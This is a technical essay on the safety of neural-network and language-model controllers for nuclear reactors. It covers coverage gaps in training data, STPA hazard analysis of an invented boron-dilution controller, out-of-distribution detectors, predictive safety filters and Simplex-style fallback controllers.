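| One block | 0.80% | 94.1% | 0.99% | 94.2% |
| One block, double width | 0.98% | 92.2% | 0.88% | 93.6% |
| Sorted inputs | 0.78% | 97.8% | 0.70% | 97.4% |
| Sorted inputs, less duplication | 0.68% | 95.3% | 0.75% | 97.0% |

In the shorter paper, the network with the smallest error was not the one that broke the limit least often. But the gap of almost 6 points is between two networks whose errors differ by a quarter, so "similar" is a loose description. The first and third rows are a fairer comparison, with errors of 0.80 and 0.78 per cent and a gap of 3.7 points. The disagreement between error and safety is smaller still in the averages over 20 networks, where the sorted designs are better on both measures. Even there, doubling the width of the plain design reduced its error by about a tenth without improving safety. The claim holds up, but in a weaker form than the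 single networks suggest.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite mismatch with the language model that writes rod commands. In one group of cases, the position it chose for a rod bank differed from the recorded one by an average of 27 steps on a scale of 180. The model still reached the demanded power most of the time in the simulator, because different rod movements can have the same effect. Imitation error alone therefore doesn't show whether a controller is safe, so developers have to run it and check how the plant responds.

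### A pump that fails faster than in training

A change of demand is a mild surprise compared with an equipment fault. For faults, the most informative test is the one by Lin and colleagues of their advisory system for coolant-pump failures in the simulated Experimental Breeder Reactor II. The system is called NAMAC, for Nearly Autonomous Management and Control, and works in four steps:

1. The first neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature.
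2. A simple search lists the available actions, each of which combines a new speed for the healthy pump with a fuel temperature at which to start the change.
3. The second neural network forecasts the highest fuel temperature that would follow from each action.
4. The system subtracts each forecast from a limit of 685 °C and recommends the action with the largest margin. If no action has a positive margin, it recommends shutting the reactor down.

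A *discrepancy checker* compares the fuel temperature after the action with the forecast. If the two differ too much, it alerts the operator and recommends a shutdown.

Ten seconds into the accident that the training data covered, NAMAC recommended raising the other pump to 150 per cent of its normal speed at once. The fuel peaked at 655.5 °C with that action, compared with 698.8 °C without it. The forecast was 664.1 °C, which was 8.6 °C too high and therefore on the cautious side.

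Lin and colleagues tested NAMAC under favorable conditions. They assumed perfect sensors and immediate knowledge of the accident, and they paused the simulator while NAMAC was computing. They also used the same simulator that had produced the training data. The team chose this deliberately, to isolate the networks' errors from other errors.

They then varied how fast the pump slowed. When it slowed at the rate used in training but to other final speeds, NAMAC classified every outcome correctly as safe or unsafe. However, the reported rates imply that all of these outcomes were safe, so this group did not test whether NAMAC can detect unsafe ones. When the pump slowed more gently than in training, NAMAC raised false alarms about only a small share of the safe outcomes. When the pump slowed faster, it classified a significant share of the unsafe outcomes as safe.

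That is the worst direction for an error, and the training data help explain it. Every training run contained the same pump failure, so all the runs followed the same path until the healthy pump responded. The forecasting network therefore had no examples from which to learn that a steeper early rise in temperature can be the start of a worse accident.

Lin and colleagues switched the discrepancy checker off for these tests, so the results describe only the networks, not the complete system. The team states that in such a case the checker detects the anomaly and recommends a shutdown, which would be a sound fallback. However, no sensor measures the fuel temperature. The "observed" value that the checker compares with the forecast is an estimate from the first neural network, which also became less accurate outside the training range. If the estimate and the forecast were both too low, they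 could agree while the fuel was hotter than either. A test with the checker on would show how often that happens.

The tests also covered missing sensor readings. Losing the reading from the high-pressure plenum, the chamber from which sodium enters the core, degraded the temperature estimate most. There are only three inputs, so losing one unsurprisingly matters.

### Good results inside the training distribution

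The highest success rates in this field come from tests within the training distribution. Lee and colleagues trained their 360-million-parameter language model on three sets of simulated power changes. They tested each version in 2,000 new runs and counted how often the final power came close to the target.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
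| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data helped. Nearly all the remaining failures at the 5 per cent level came from commands that moved two rod banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts.

The largest version did worst on the smallest changes. It succeeded in 86 per cent of the runs that required a change of less than 10 per cent, and in all the runs with larger changes. Even the 86 per cent overstates the controller's ability, because a controller that does nothing ends up within 5 per cent of a target that is only 3 per cent away.

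In the main experiment, the rods started from the same two positions in every training and test run. Lee and colleagues also swapped the starting positions of the two banks, but they trained a new version on both arrangements to do this. The new version came within 5 per cent of the target in 99.6 per cent of runs from the original positions and 90.3 per cent of runs from the swapped ones, where its largest error was 21.2 per cent. They retrained the model again before testing it on a second simulator. These experiments show that the training method works for more than one set-up, but not how a finished controller behaves when the set-up changes without warning.

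The task also cannot test whether errors accumulate, which is how the boron controllers failed. The simulator accepts one command, runs to the end and returns the final power, so the model never has to act from a state that its own earlier mistake produced. Lee and colleagues write that their results do not show that the model would remain reliable outside the training distribution.

The evidence is even weaker for reinforcement learning on microreactors. Lee and colleagues note that several studies, often using simplified simulators, report better tracking than a PID controller with fixed settings. They also criticise the fact that most learned controllers are judged by average error or a single run, rather than by how often they succeed over many independent runs.

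*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes early work on a neural network that controls a simulated reactor modelled on Westinghouse's eVinci design. The network sets the positions of the control drums, which are cylinders at the edge of the core that absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on which way they face. It has to hold the chain reaction steady and spread the power evenly around the core. The network was trained on a fast approximate model built from data produced by a slower, more detailed physics code.

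The better of two training methods brought reactivity to within 0.0001 of zero and kept the measure of uneven power at about 1.002, against a limit of 1.02. These are good results for a search among steady states. The study lists temperature control and load-following with changing power as future work, so it did not test the network on an unfamiliar power schedule. Its conclusions also report no trial with noisy readings or a stuck drum.

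*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports an experiment on a real fusion machine. A trained controller with fixed weights held the plasma's height but became less effective once the plasma current began to ramp down, because the machine then no longer matched the model.

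## Tracing an unsafe command back to its causes

A failed simulator run shows that a controller gave an unsafe command, but not whether the requirements, the code or the training data were at fault. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify the cause, ideally before anything has failed. Older methods are designed to find broken parts, so they are poorly suited to a network that can give an unsafe command while working as it was trained to.

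### When no part has failed

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event. The analyst works down through its possible causes, joined by AND and OR, to the failures of single components. Suppose the event is too much clean water in a reactor's cooling circuit, which dilutes the boron and raises reactivity. The causes below it might include a valve that sticks open, a pump that won't stop, and a computer that crashes with its output stuck on. A *failure modes and effects analysis* works in the opposite direction, using a table that lists components, the ways each can fail, and what happens to the plant as a result.

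Suppose a learned controller orders dilution for a power increase that the grid operator has just cancelled. The valve opens as commanded, the pump runs, and the computer executes the network correctly, so none of the failures in the tree or the table has occurred. The analyst can add a box labelled "controller orders unneeded dilution", but the tree doesn't help find the causes that belong beneath it. Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022), in *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, call static fault trees severely limited in modelling timing, interactions between components and the physical process. Detailed failure tables for software are hard to complete because suppliers keep their code secret, and variables depend on each other so heavily that analysts can't predict what one wrong value will do.

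*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered the ground. The sensors were also expected to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this, and the programmers had set the software to start early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres up. This is the most probable explanation, but nobody could confirm it because the lander sent no data during its descent. On this account, no component failed, and the error was in the requirements.

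### Hazards and the control loop

Nancy Leveson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within its safety constraints, whether or not a part has broken. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control loops, lists the commands that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. The example here is an imaginary boron controller, a neural network much like the ones Beja-Battais and colleagues tested.

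A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the plant refuse to accept. Three are enough here: radiation harms people (L-1), the fuel suffers damage (L-2), and the plant stops producing power (L-3). A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions:

- H-1: the power distribution in the core is outside its permitted band (L-2, L-3).
- H-2: the reactor has too little shutdown margin, which is the amount by which dropping the rods would push reactivity below zero (L-1, L-2).

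"The dilution valve sticks open" would be a bad entry in a list of hazards, because it names one component and draws attention away from other ways of reaching the same state. A hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "the axial offset must stay within its band".

In a control loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the controller's *control algorithm*, which chooses the command, from its *process model*, which holds its information about the state of the plant. The boron controller sends commands to the pumps and valves that inject clean water or acid. Its feedback includes power, axial offset, rod position, boron concentration and an estimate of xenon, and the grid operator supplies a schedule of planned demand. Plant operators supervise the controller and can take over from it.

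A conventional controller works alongside the boron controller and moves the rods to hold the coolant temperature. The drawing has to include the rod controller because dilution raises reactivity, which warms the coolant and makes the rod controller push the rods in. Deeper rods shift power towards the bottom of the core and reduce the shutdown margin. The boron controller can therefore cause both hazards even though it doesn't command the rods.

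An engineer can usually find the process model in a conventional program, for instance as a variable that holds the xenon level, but in a neural network it is spread over the inputs and weights. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues more generally that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need to be reinterpreted for trained controllers.

### Four kinds of unsafe dilution command

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when the plant needs it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete. Because STPA is a worst-case method, an action still counts as unsafe even if the protection system would probably contain the result.

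The context has to describe the true state of the plant. "Dilutes while the rods are already deep" is a proper entry, but "dilutes because the rod reading is wrong" already gives a cause. Causes belong to the last step, where the analyst writes *loss scenarios*. Some of these explain why a sound command might not take effect, for example because a pipe is blocked, and others explain why the controller would give an unsafe command. For unsafe commands, the handbook distinguishes a flawed specified algorithm from a flawed implementation of it, much like the distinction between requirement errors and software defects. Its list of causes has no entry for training data, so the analyst of a learned controller has to remember to look for coverage gaps, which come closest to an inadequate process model.

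The table gives one unsafe action of each type and three ways it could arise.

| Unsafe action | Requirement error | Software defect | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: no dilution while xenon builds up and the rods are almost fully out (H-1) | The reward charges for every kilogram of water and leaves out rod position, so waiting scores best. | A check compares a flow in kilograms per minute with a limit in kilograms per second and blocks the command. | Power never stayed low for more than four hours in training, so the network never had to dilute this much. |
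| Given when harmful: dilution just after the grid operator cancels a power increase (H-1, H-2) | The specification assumes half an hour's notice of any change, so it lets the controller carry out a fixed half-hour plan. | The data link fails, and the program keeps supplying the old schedule. | The requirements cover cancellations, but no training run contains one. |
| Too late: dilution starts when xenon is already falling (H-1, H-2) | The specification assumes that dilution acts at once, so the controller waits until the rods have almost no travel left. | A time-zone error shifts the planned demand by two hours. | Every training run had a single power cut. After a second cut in the same night, xenon peaks sooner. |
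| Too long: dilution continues after boron has reached its target (H-1, H-2) | The specification assumes that the boron meter shows the present value, but a sample takes ten minutes to reach it. | The message to stop gets lost, and the pump controller keeps carrying out the last command. | All training data come from the end of a fuel cycle, when the same amount of water removes much less boron. |

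Some rough numbers for the last row show how much ten minutes matter. If clean water enters at a rate q and mixes with a mass M of coolant, the boron concentration C falls as

$$C(t) = C_0\, e^{-qt/M}$$

If 200 tonnes of coolant start with 1,000 parts per million of boron and are accidentally diluted with 10 kilograms of water per second, the boron concentration falls by about 30 parts per million in ten minutes. If each part per million removed adds 0.00008 to reactivity, the total increase is 0.0024, about a third of the delayed-neutron fraction β at PUR-1. The control rods have to go in far enough to offset this increase.

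The slow meter and the lost message could leave identical records of pump flow, so investigators can't identify the cause from that record alone. Each cause needs a different repair. For the slow meter, the specification has to allow for the delay. For the lost message, the pump controller has to stop when messages cease. For a gap in the training data, the network needs data from the whole fuel cycle.

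### How an assumption gets through every test

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single factors, such as "slow meter", because such a list hides how the factors combine. The following invented chain illustrates how they can combine in a learned controller.

1. The requirements say that the grid operator never reverses a planned change in power with less than half an hour's notice. That is true when the team writes it.
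2. A programmer builds the scenario generator from the requirements, so simulated demand never reverses at short notice either.
3. The generator produces 10,000 runs. The team trains the network on 9,000 of them and keeps 1,000 for testing.
4. The network holds the axial offset within its band in 998 of the 1,000 test runs, and the plant accepts it.
5. Two years later the grid operator begins to allow reversals at ten minutes' notice. One night it cancels an increase for which the controller has been diluting. The network carries on diluting, and the offset leaves its band.

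Everyone in this chain checked their work against the previous document and found that the two agreed. The code has no defect. A false assumption in the requirements caused a gap in the training data, and testing didn't reveal it because the test data had the same gap.

Both the requirement and the network have to be corrected. Correcting only the requirement leaves the network's weights unchanged. Adding reversals to the generator and retraining the network may let it pass a new test that includes them, but other parts of the plant may still depend on the incorrect sentence in the requirements. Suppose the data link's programmers made it fetch the demand schedule only every thirty minutes, because the schedule was not supposed to change in between. The retrained network, which receives cancellations at once in the simulator, may then work from a cancelled schedule for most of half an hour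 at the plant. Twenty minutes of dilution at half flow would remove the same 30 parts per million as before. Alarm settings and operators' procedures may also depend on the sentence, and the next team to rebuild the generator from the requirements will leave the reversals out again.

A backup network doesn't solve the problem if it learned from the same data, even if other people designed it. In every training example, the planned demand for the next half hour came true. Training therefore never penalized either network for relying on the schedule, and both will probably keep diluting. All four designs did badly in the demand-reversal tests. Two networks may still give different outputs on a reversal, and a large difference could usefully alert the operators, but agreement would be only weak evidence that their outputs are safe.

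Adelard suggests that developers might get some diversity by changing the order of the training data or using different subsets, though the effects are unpredictable. It says that incomplete requirements and incorrect training data may call for much greater diversity. In this case, that might mean a backup designed from the current grid rules, or a simple rule that stops dilution when the rods are too deep. Such a rule needs no assumption about demand.

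STPA could expose the false assumption before training. Once the analyst lists "dilution just after a cancellation" as an unsafe control action, they have to explain how it could happen, which leads them to the notice period. They can then rewrite the entry as a constraint, such as "the controller must stop diluting within two minutes of a cancellation". This gives them a new requirement and a test that the original generator could not have produced.

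The analysis has to start before deployment, though. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that most studies considered only operation after deployment. In the invented chain, the mistake had already been made by then. Analysts can draw a second loop around development, with the developers as the controller, training as the process, and test results as the feedback. This makes the flaw easy to see, because the feedback comes from the same generator it is supposed to check. The survey proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on cases that include a learned emergency-braking system.

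### What nuclear engineers have done with it

Nuclear engineers have tried to combine STPA with fault trees, which plant risk studies already use. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier combination, HAZCADS, in which analysts find unsafe control actions with STPA, place them in a fault tree, and look for single failures that could cause the top event. Chen and colleagues found this method unclear for systems with several layers of redundancy. Idaho National Laboratory therefore developed *redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis* (RESHA), a variant that traces common-cause failures through redundant parts.

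Chen and colleagues tried RESHA on a display system modelled on that of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor design. The display tells operators whether the core is getting enough cooling. The team diagrammed the hardware and built a fault tree for the event that an operator fails to shut the reactor down and damage follows. The tree had 41 random hardware failures, 33 branches for components that lose a signal they depend on, and 26 software branches left open to be filled in using STPA.

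STPA in its original form was of little use for analyzing displays, because they give no commands. RESHA therefore adds the *unsafe information flow*, in which one component passes false data to another that relies on them. This addition is also useful for learned systems. In the NAMAC advisory system, the network that estimates fuel temperature doesn't move any equipment, but an estimate that is too low can still lead to a bad recommendation.

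An analyst using RESHA may still miss a shared training set, because the first stage is a drawing of the hardware, in which two networks on separate computers look independent. Chen and colleagues count a shared design as a source of common-cause failure, so the analyst could include the training data there, but would have to think of it. Their example is also partly guesswork, because they pieced the design together from published documents and assumed that its two redundant divisions were identical. They present the results as a demonstration. Bao and colleagues, who made RESHA part of their wider risk framework, treat AI-aided control as a future application.

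*Uncertainty quantification and software risk analysis for digital twins* (Lin, Bao and Dinh, 2021), a review in *Annals of Nuclear Energy*, proposes a two-tier assessment for learned models. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular piece of equipment or plant, and NAMAC's networks are examples. The bottom-up tier quantifies the uncertainty in the models, and the top-down tier analyses the risks of the software.

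The invented chain shows why both top-down and bottom-up analysis are needed. A bottom-up check on the original test data would find only small errors and raise no concern. An analyst who started from a power distribution outside its band would be more likely to trace the problem to the notice period, but couldn't say how badly the network performs once the assumption fails. Bottom-up analysis also matters for coverage. In their own NAMAC study, Lin and colleagues rated coverage of the control settings as a high-impact source of uncertainty.

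Adelard wants analysts to have a catalogue of the ways AI systems go wrong, which it calls *pathologies*. Examples include invented output and data drift. It distinguishes each pathology from its causes, which lie in the algorithm, data or software, and from its symptoms, which people can observe. In the boron case, the pathology might be reliance on an outdated schedule, caused by a generator that produced no reversals, and the symptom might be continued dilution as demand falls. Different types of AI have different pathologies, and some pathologies produce no visible symptom.

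Adelard also proposes turning the catalogue into *guidewords*, short prompts that analysts apply to each part of a system. Older methods use words such as "more" and "less" for flows. "Outdated" or "never seen in training" might work for a network's inputs. But Adelard lists the catalogue as a subject for research, so analysts can't yet rely on it.

### Imagination and missing probabilities

STPA depends on the analyst's imagination. If no analyst thinks of a cancelled power increase, it won't be in the table. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reduces this dependence by splitting each context into variables with a few values, so that a computer can help generate the combinations. His examples include the command to close a main steam isolation valve in a pressurised water reactor.

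For the boron controller, the variables might be xenon (rising, steady or falling), rods (deep, middle or out), demand (rising, steady or falling) and schedule (valid or cancelled). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 contexts. For each one, the analyst has to judge whether diluting would be hazardous and whether not diluting would be. An analyst who leaves out the schedule gets a table of 27 contexts that looks just as complete. The procedure is very good at finding overlooked combinations, but people still have to supply the variables. Similarly, the handbook's claim of completeness covers only the four types of unsafe action, not the contexts. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, extends the formal approach to loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps.

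Analysts also need imagination to use fault trees and failure tables. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which could be true even if the alternatives cost more. It proposes using language models to help, and Idaho National Laboratory has also investigated using generative AI in hazard analysis. A model might well suggest a scenario that a tired team had missed, such as a cancelled schedule, but experts would still have to judge its suggestions.

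The other main objection is that STPA yields no probabilities, so a team that has identified 200 unsafe actions can't tell which are likely. The team can rank them by the losses they lead to, but then two routes to fuel damage rank equally even if one is a thousand times as likely. Leveson and Thomas reply that such probabilities require random events, and software doesn't fail at random. Their reply is convincing for the false notice period, which is either in the requirements or not, but less so for the plant, because somebody could estimate the frequency of short-notice reversals from grid records.

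RESHA is a compromise in which analysts use STPA to find software failures and other methods to assign them probabilities. Those probabilities rest on the judgements about human error described earlier. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* excludes risk quantification. It explains that digital systems malfunction more often because of how people designed and developed them, and it concentrates on finding and removing those causes.

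## Guards that act while the controller is running

Hazard analysis finds only the unsafe commands that somebody thinks of, so run-time guards must catch the rest by checking the controller at every decision. Adelard sorts automatic guards by what they monitor: the inputs and surroundings, the network's internal state, or its outputs. When a guard detects a problem, the system must either enter a safe state or switch to another controller. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could replace an AI component, and expects a human to take over. Reactor control is easier because model-predictive and PID controllers can already do the job, so an automatic fallback usually exists.

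### From a distance to an alarm

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each plant state, for example by its distance from the nearest training point, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using calibration data, which are familiar states that the network did not train on. They score these states and set the threshold so that only a small share, such as 1 per cent, score above it.

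If a controller decides once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of ordinary states produces about 14 false alarms a day. These tend to come in clusters, because one minute's state resembles the next. Flagging 0.1 per cent still gives one or two a day. To get one false alarm a year, the threshold would have to flag only about 2 in a million ordinary states, and 10,000 calibration states are far too few to locate it. A higher threshold also lets more unfamiliar states through. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that missed alarms may permit hazardous operation, while false ones cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to disregard alerts.

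Limiting false alarms over a whole run makes more sense. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a monitor that checks a learned safety condition. The monitor accumulates evidence from step to step, and as long as the condition is valid, the chance of any alarm during the run stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5 per cent and two-day runs, a reactor would have at most about nine false alarms a year on average.

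All such thresholds depend on the calibration data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector on successful robot runs, notes that its false-alarm guarantee assumes later runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. An ageing pump or a new pattern of demand would break that assumption. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that this kind of calibration also can't guarantee that failures will be detected, because that would require failure data or assumptions about what the unfamiliar situations look like.

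### A detector for pump accidents

Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, tested a detector on a network that estimates peak fuel temperature for NAMAC, the advisory system for coolant-pump failures. They call the method LADDR. It finds the nearest training sample and computes

$$L = e^{-2D}$$

where D is the distance to that sample, with each quantity divided by its own scale. An exact match gives L = 1, and L shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. Engineers choose the scales by deciding how far from a training point L should drop to 0.2. If that distance is 0.18, L reaches 0.5 at about 0.08. The team accepted predictions with L above 0.5 and rejected the rest, a boundary they describe as arbitrary.

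LADDR checks both the network's inputs (coolant flow and the sodium temperature above the core) and its predicted temperature against the training data. It can therefore reject a prediction made from familiar inputs if the training data pair similar inputs with a very different output temperature.

Choosing the scales involves a trade-off between accepting wrong predictions and rejecting correct ones. On the training data, the scales that rejected every wrong prediction also rejected 10.5 per cent of the correct ones. With the scales that accepted every correct prediction, 11.6 per cent of the accepted predictions were wrong. The table gives the results on test data, where a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the simulated temperature by more than 10 °C. The failing pump kept at least 50 per cent of its speed in the milder accidents, as in training, but slowed to less than 39 per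 cent or stopped in the severe ones.

| | Milder accidents | Severe accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Wrong, before filtering | 24% | 27% |
| Wrong, among those accepted | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

LADDR cut the share of wrong predictions to about a fifth in both groups, a good result for such a simple rule. In the severe accidents, however, it also discarded more than a third of the correct estimates, when operators would want them most. The test was also easier than it looks. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network poor, so many of its errors were probably large, and a well-trained network might make subtler ones. All the data came from a simulator, and three quantities are very few compared with the boron controllers' 52 inputs. With that many inputs, the nearest training point can be far away even in harmless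 conditions.

*Application of Out-of-distribution Detection for Reliability Determination of Machine Learning Predictions* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) presents the same method as a way to detect when a network has become irrelevant because its plant has changed, suddenly or gradually. The method may be better suited to this than to minute-by-minute protection, since a slow rise in the rejection rate can prompt a review without anyone having to act at once.

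### Familiar inputs, wrong answers

A small distance from the training data means that the data contain something similar, but the network may still have learned the wrong answer there. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) measured this difference between similarity and accuracy on a network that forecasts 72 hours of a severe accident in a South Korean reactor design. The network substitutes for a slower physics code, and a screen sends any forecast that is too far from the training data to that code.

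The screen's threshold was so strict that it accepted only 202 of the reference model's 550 forecasts. None of the 202 was a gross failure, meaning a forecast less accurate than a flat line at each quantity's average. But across four trained versions, nearly 9 per cent of the accepted forecasts failed an engineering check, for example by missing the peak temperature at the core exit by more than 100 degrees, compared with about 21 per cent without the screen. The distance score ranked gross failures well, but it ranked these more moderate failures, which still matter to an engineer, only slightly better than chance.

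Some networks also report a confidence value. Adelard warns that this value is at best an approximation, that it should not be read as a probability, and that it usually comes from the same network it is supposed to check.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs therefore help mainly with coverage gaps. They also happen to catch some software defects, such as a unit error that sends a temperature far outside the training range. They miss scaling errors that turn one ordinary temperature into another, and they miss wrong labels, because a mislabelled state is still familiar from training. They do little about requirement errors. If the reward left out the axial offset, the network neglects it even in the most familiar states. Detectors flag a false assumption only when the inputs show that it has failed, as they might when a power increase is cancelled, if the demand schedule reaches the detector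 in time. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors at present.

### How a safety filter decides

A safety filter judges the proposed command and ignores how familiar the situation is. Beja-Battais and colleagues took theirs from Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*. The network has to propose a whole sequence of commands, such as the injection rates for the next half hour. At each decision, the filter works as follows:

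1. It reads the plant's state and simulates the proposed sequence to the end of the horizon.
2. It checks every limit at every simulated step. Hose and colleagues also require the simulation to end in a *terminal set*, a region where a simple, known controller can hold the plant indefinitely.
3. If any check fails, it uses the fallback. For Hose and colleagues, this is the safe plan left over from the previous decision. For Beja-Battais and colleagues, it is a fresh search by the expert controller.
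4. If all checks pass, the proposal may go ahead. Hose and colleagues first compare its cost with that of the leftover plan and keep the cheaper one.
5. It sends only the first command to the plant and starts again at the next decision.

None of these steps depends on the network being well trained. A badly trained network makes the filter use its fallback more often, which takes more time or reduces performance. In two simulated benchmarks, Hose and colleagues found that the filter stopped the network from breaking its limits, and that the filtered network computed 10 to 10,000 times faster than a full search.

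As a fallback, a leftover plan is available immediately, whereas a search by the expert is slow. Beja-Battais and colleagues stop the search after 30 rounds of improvement to save time, so it could end without finding a safe answer, perhaps in the same difficult situations that caused the filter to call the expert.

### Running out of safe plans

*Recursive feasibility* means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next decision. The terminal set provides this guarantee. If f is the plant model, K the simple controller and X the terminal set, the requirement is

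$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, K(x)) \in X$$

so the simple controller never lets the plant leave the set. Now take a safe plan of N commands that ends in X. The plant carries out the first command. The other N − 1 still lead safely into X, and one more command from K keeps the plant there. Together they form a new safe plan of N commands, which the filter gets without any search. The same step works at every later decision, provided the plant starts with one safe plan, which is easy to find in a steady state.

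Beja-Battais and colleagues could not compute a terminal set for their reactor model, which has many variables and mixes changes that take less than a second with changes that take hours. Their filter checks the next 30 minutes and guarantees nothing after that.

As an exaggerated example, suppose boric acid takes 35 minutes to have any effect, and xenon will push the axial offset past its limit in 35 minutes unless the controller adds acid now. The network proposes to do nothing, and the filter allows it because it predicts no breach in the next 30 minutes. Five minutes later the filter predicts the breach, but acid injected then would act five minutes too late. No safe plan is left, so calling the expert doesn't help. A pump that is too weak to keep up with the xenon can cause the same problem. Beja-Battais and colleagues' filter still kept about 98.5 per cent of the runs with demand reversals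 within the limit, so such cases seem to have been uncommon in their simulator.

A published guarantee may also be weaker than it sounds. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for any neural policy, as long as the terminal set has the required property. For two of its four examples, a quadcopter and a chain of masses, that property was checked at many sample points but not proved. A reactor has far more possible states that such a check could miss.

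A plain filter cannot find a safe plan once a disturbance has pushed the plant over a limit. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the method to bring the plant back within the limit, and a reactor version would also need this ability.

### When the guard has the wrong plant

The induction above depends on the plant doing what the model predicts. The neutron detectors behind cold water read 95 per cent when true power is 100, so the network proposes to withdraw rods until the reading is back at 100. If the filter's model also equates the reading with true power, the simulation ends at 100 per cent with every limit satisfied, and the filter approves a command that takes the reactor to about 105. The guard then has the same requirement error as the controller, and its approval may make everyone more confident in the result.

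Engineers can allow for an imperfect model by tightening the limits. If e_k is the largest forecast error they expect k minutes ahead, the filter for the boron controller would require

$$\left|AO_k - AO_k^{\text{ref}}\right| \le 5 - e_k$$

If the error can grow by 0.05 percentage points a minute, a plan may deviate by at most 3.5 points at the end of half an hour. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses this idea. Its filter surrounds the forecast with a widening tube that contains the plant's true path with a stated probability. This works well for small, known inaccuracies. But the team has to supply e_k, and it won't include the cold-water effect if it doesn't know about it.

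The filter is the best of these guards against gaps in the network's training data, because it can block a bad proposal whatever the cause. It also stops many bad commands caused by defects in the training code, unless its own model contains the same defect. If the training code and the filter's model both used the same wrong iodine decay rate, the filter would approve xenon compensation that comes too early. The filter also can't detect defects that take effect after it approves a command, such as a conversion error between the approved command and the motor.

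### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, runs a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts alongside a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. A switch monitors the plant's state and leaves the high-performance controller in charge while that state is well inside the region from which the simple controller can recover. When the state nears the edge of that region, the switch transfers control to the simple controller.

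For the boron controller, the simple controller might stop all dilution, leave coolant temperature to the rods and add boric acid if the rods go too deep. Engineers work out the recovery region in advance, so the switch only has to check whether the present state lies inside it. A reviewer can probably understand such a switch more easily than a nonlinear search that has to finish by a deadline. But the simple controller can recover from fewer states than a half-hour optimiser, so the switch has to act earlier and more often. It also hands over control for a period, whereas a safety filter may replace a single command and return control to the network ten minutes later.

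*Model predictive shielding* lies between the two. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that this method predicts the state the proposed command would lead to, then simulates a fixed backup policy from that state to check whether the policy could keep the plant within its limits. The method needs no search and no map of the recovery region, but it needs an accurate model while the plant is running.

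Simplex protects against any coverage gap or defect in the learned controller, but not against false assumptions built into both controllers. For example, a simple controller that relies on the reading from the detector behind cold water withdraws the rods just as the network does.

The simplest guard limits the commands the network can issue. Adelard advises that where an AI system acts automatically, a monitor may have to keep it within an operating region known to be safe. Ideally, this region includes only states in which the plant is safe and the AI system works well. Narrower limits are easier to check but reduce the benefit of using AI.

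The monitor has to limit the total dilution or the depth of the rods as well as each command, because commands that are each within the cap can add up to a large change in reactivity. In the earlier plant, with 200 tonnes of coolant and 1,000 parts per million of boron, diluting at a cap of 2 kilograms of water per second adds only about 0.0005 to reactivity in ten minutes, but about 0.0056 in two hours. A cap on commands also doesn't help if the controller does nothing when it needs to act.

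### Can the protection system excuse the controller?

Supporters of learned controllers can argue that neither the controller nor its runtime guards need to be perfect, because the protection system is separate, simple and thoroughly tested. In their view, whatever the network does, a measurement eventually crosses its limit and the protection system drops the control rods. Operators are also standing by. The harm from a controller error is then, on this argument, purely economic, since the owner loses some electricity production but nobody is exposed to radiation.

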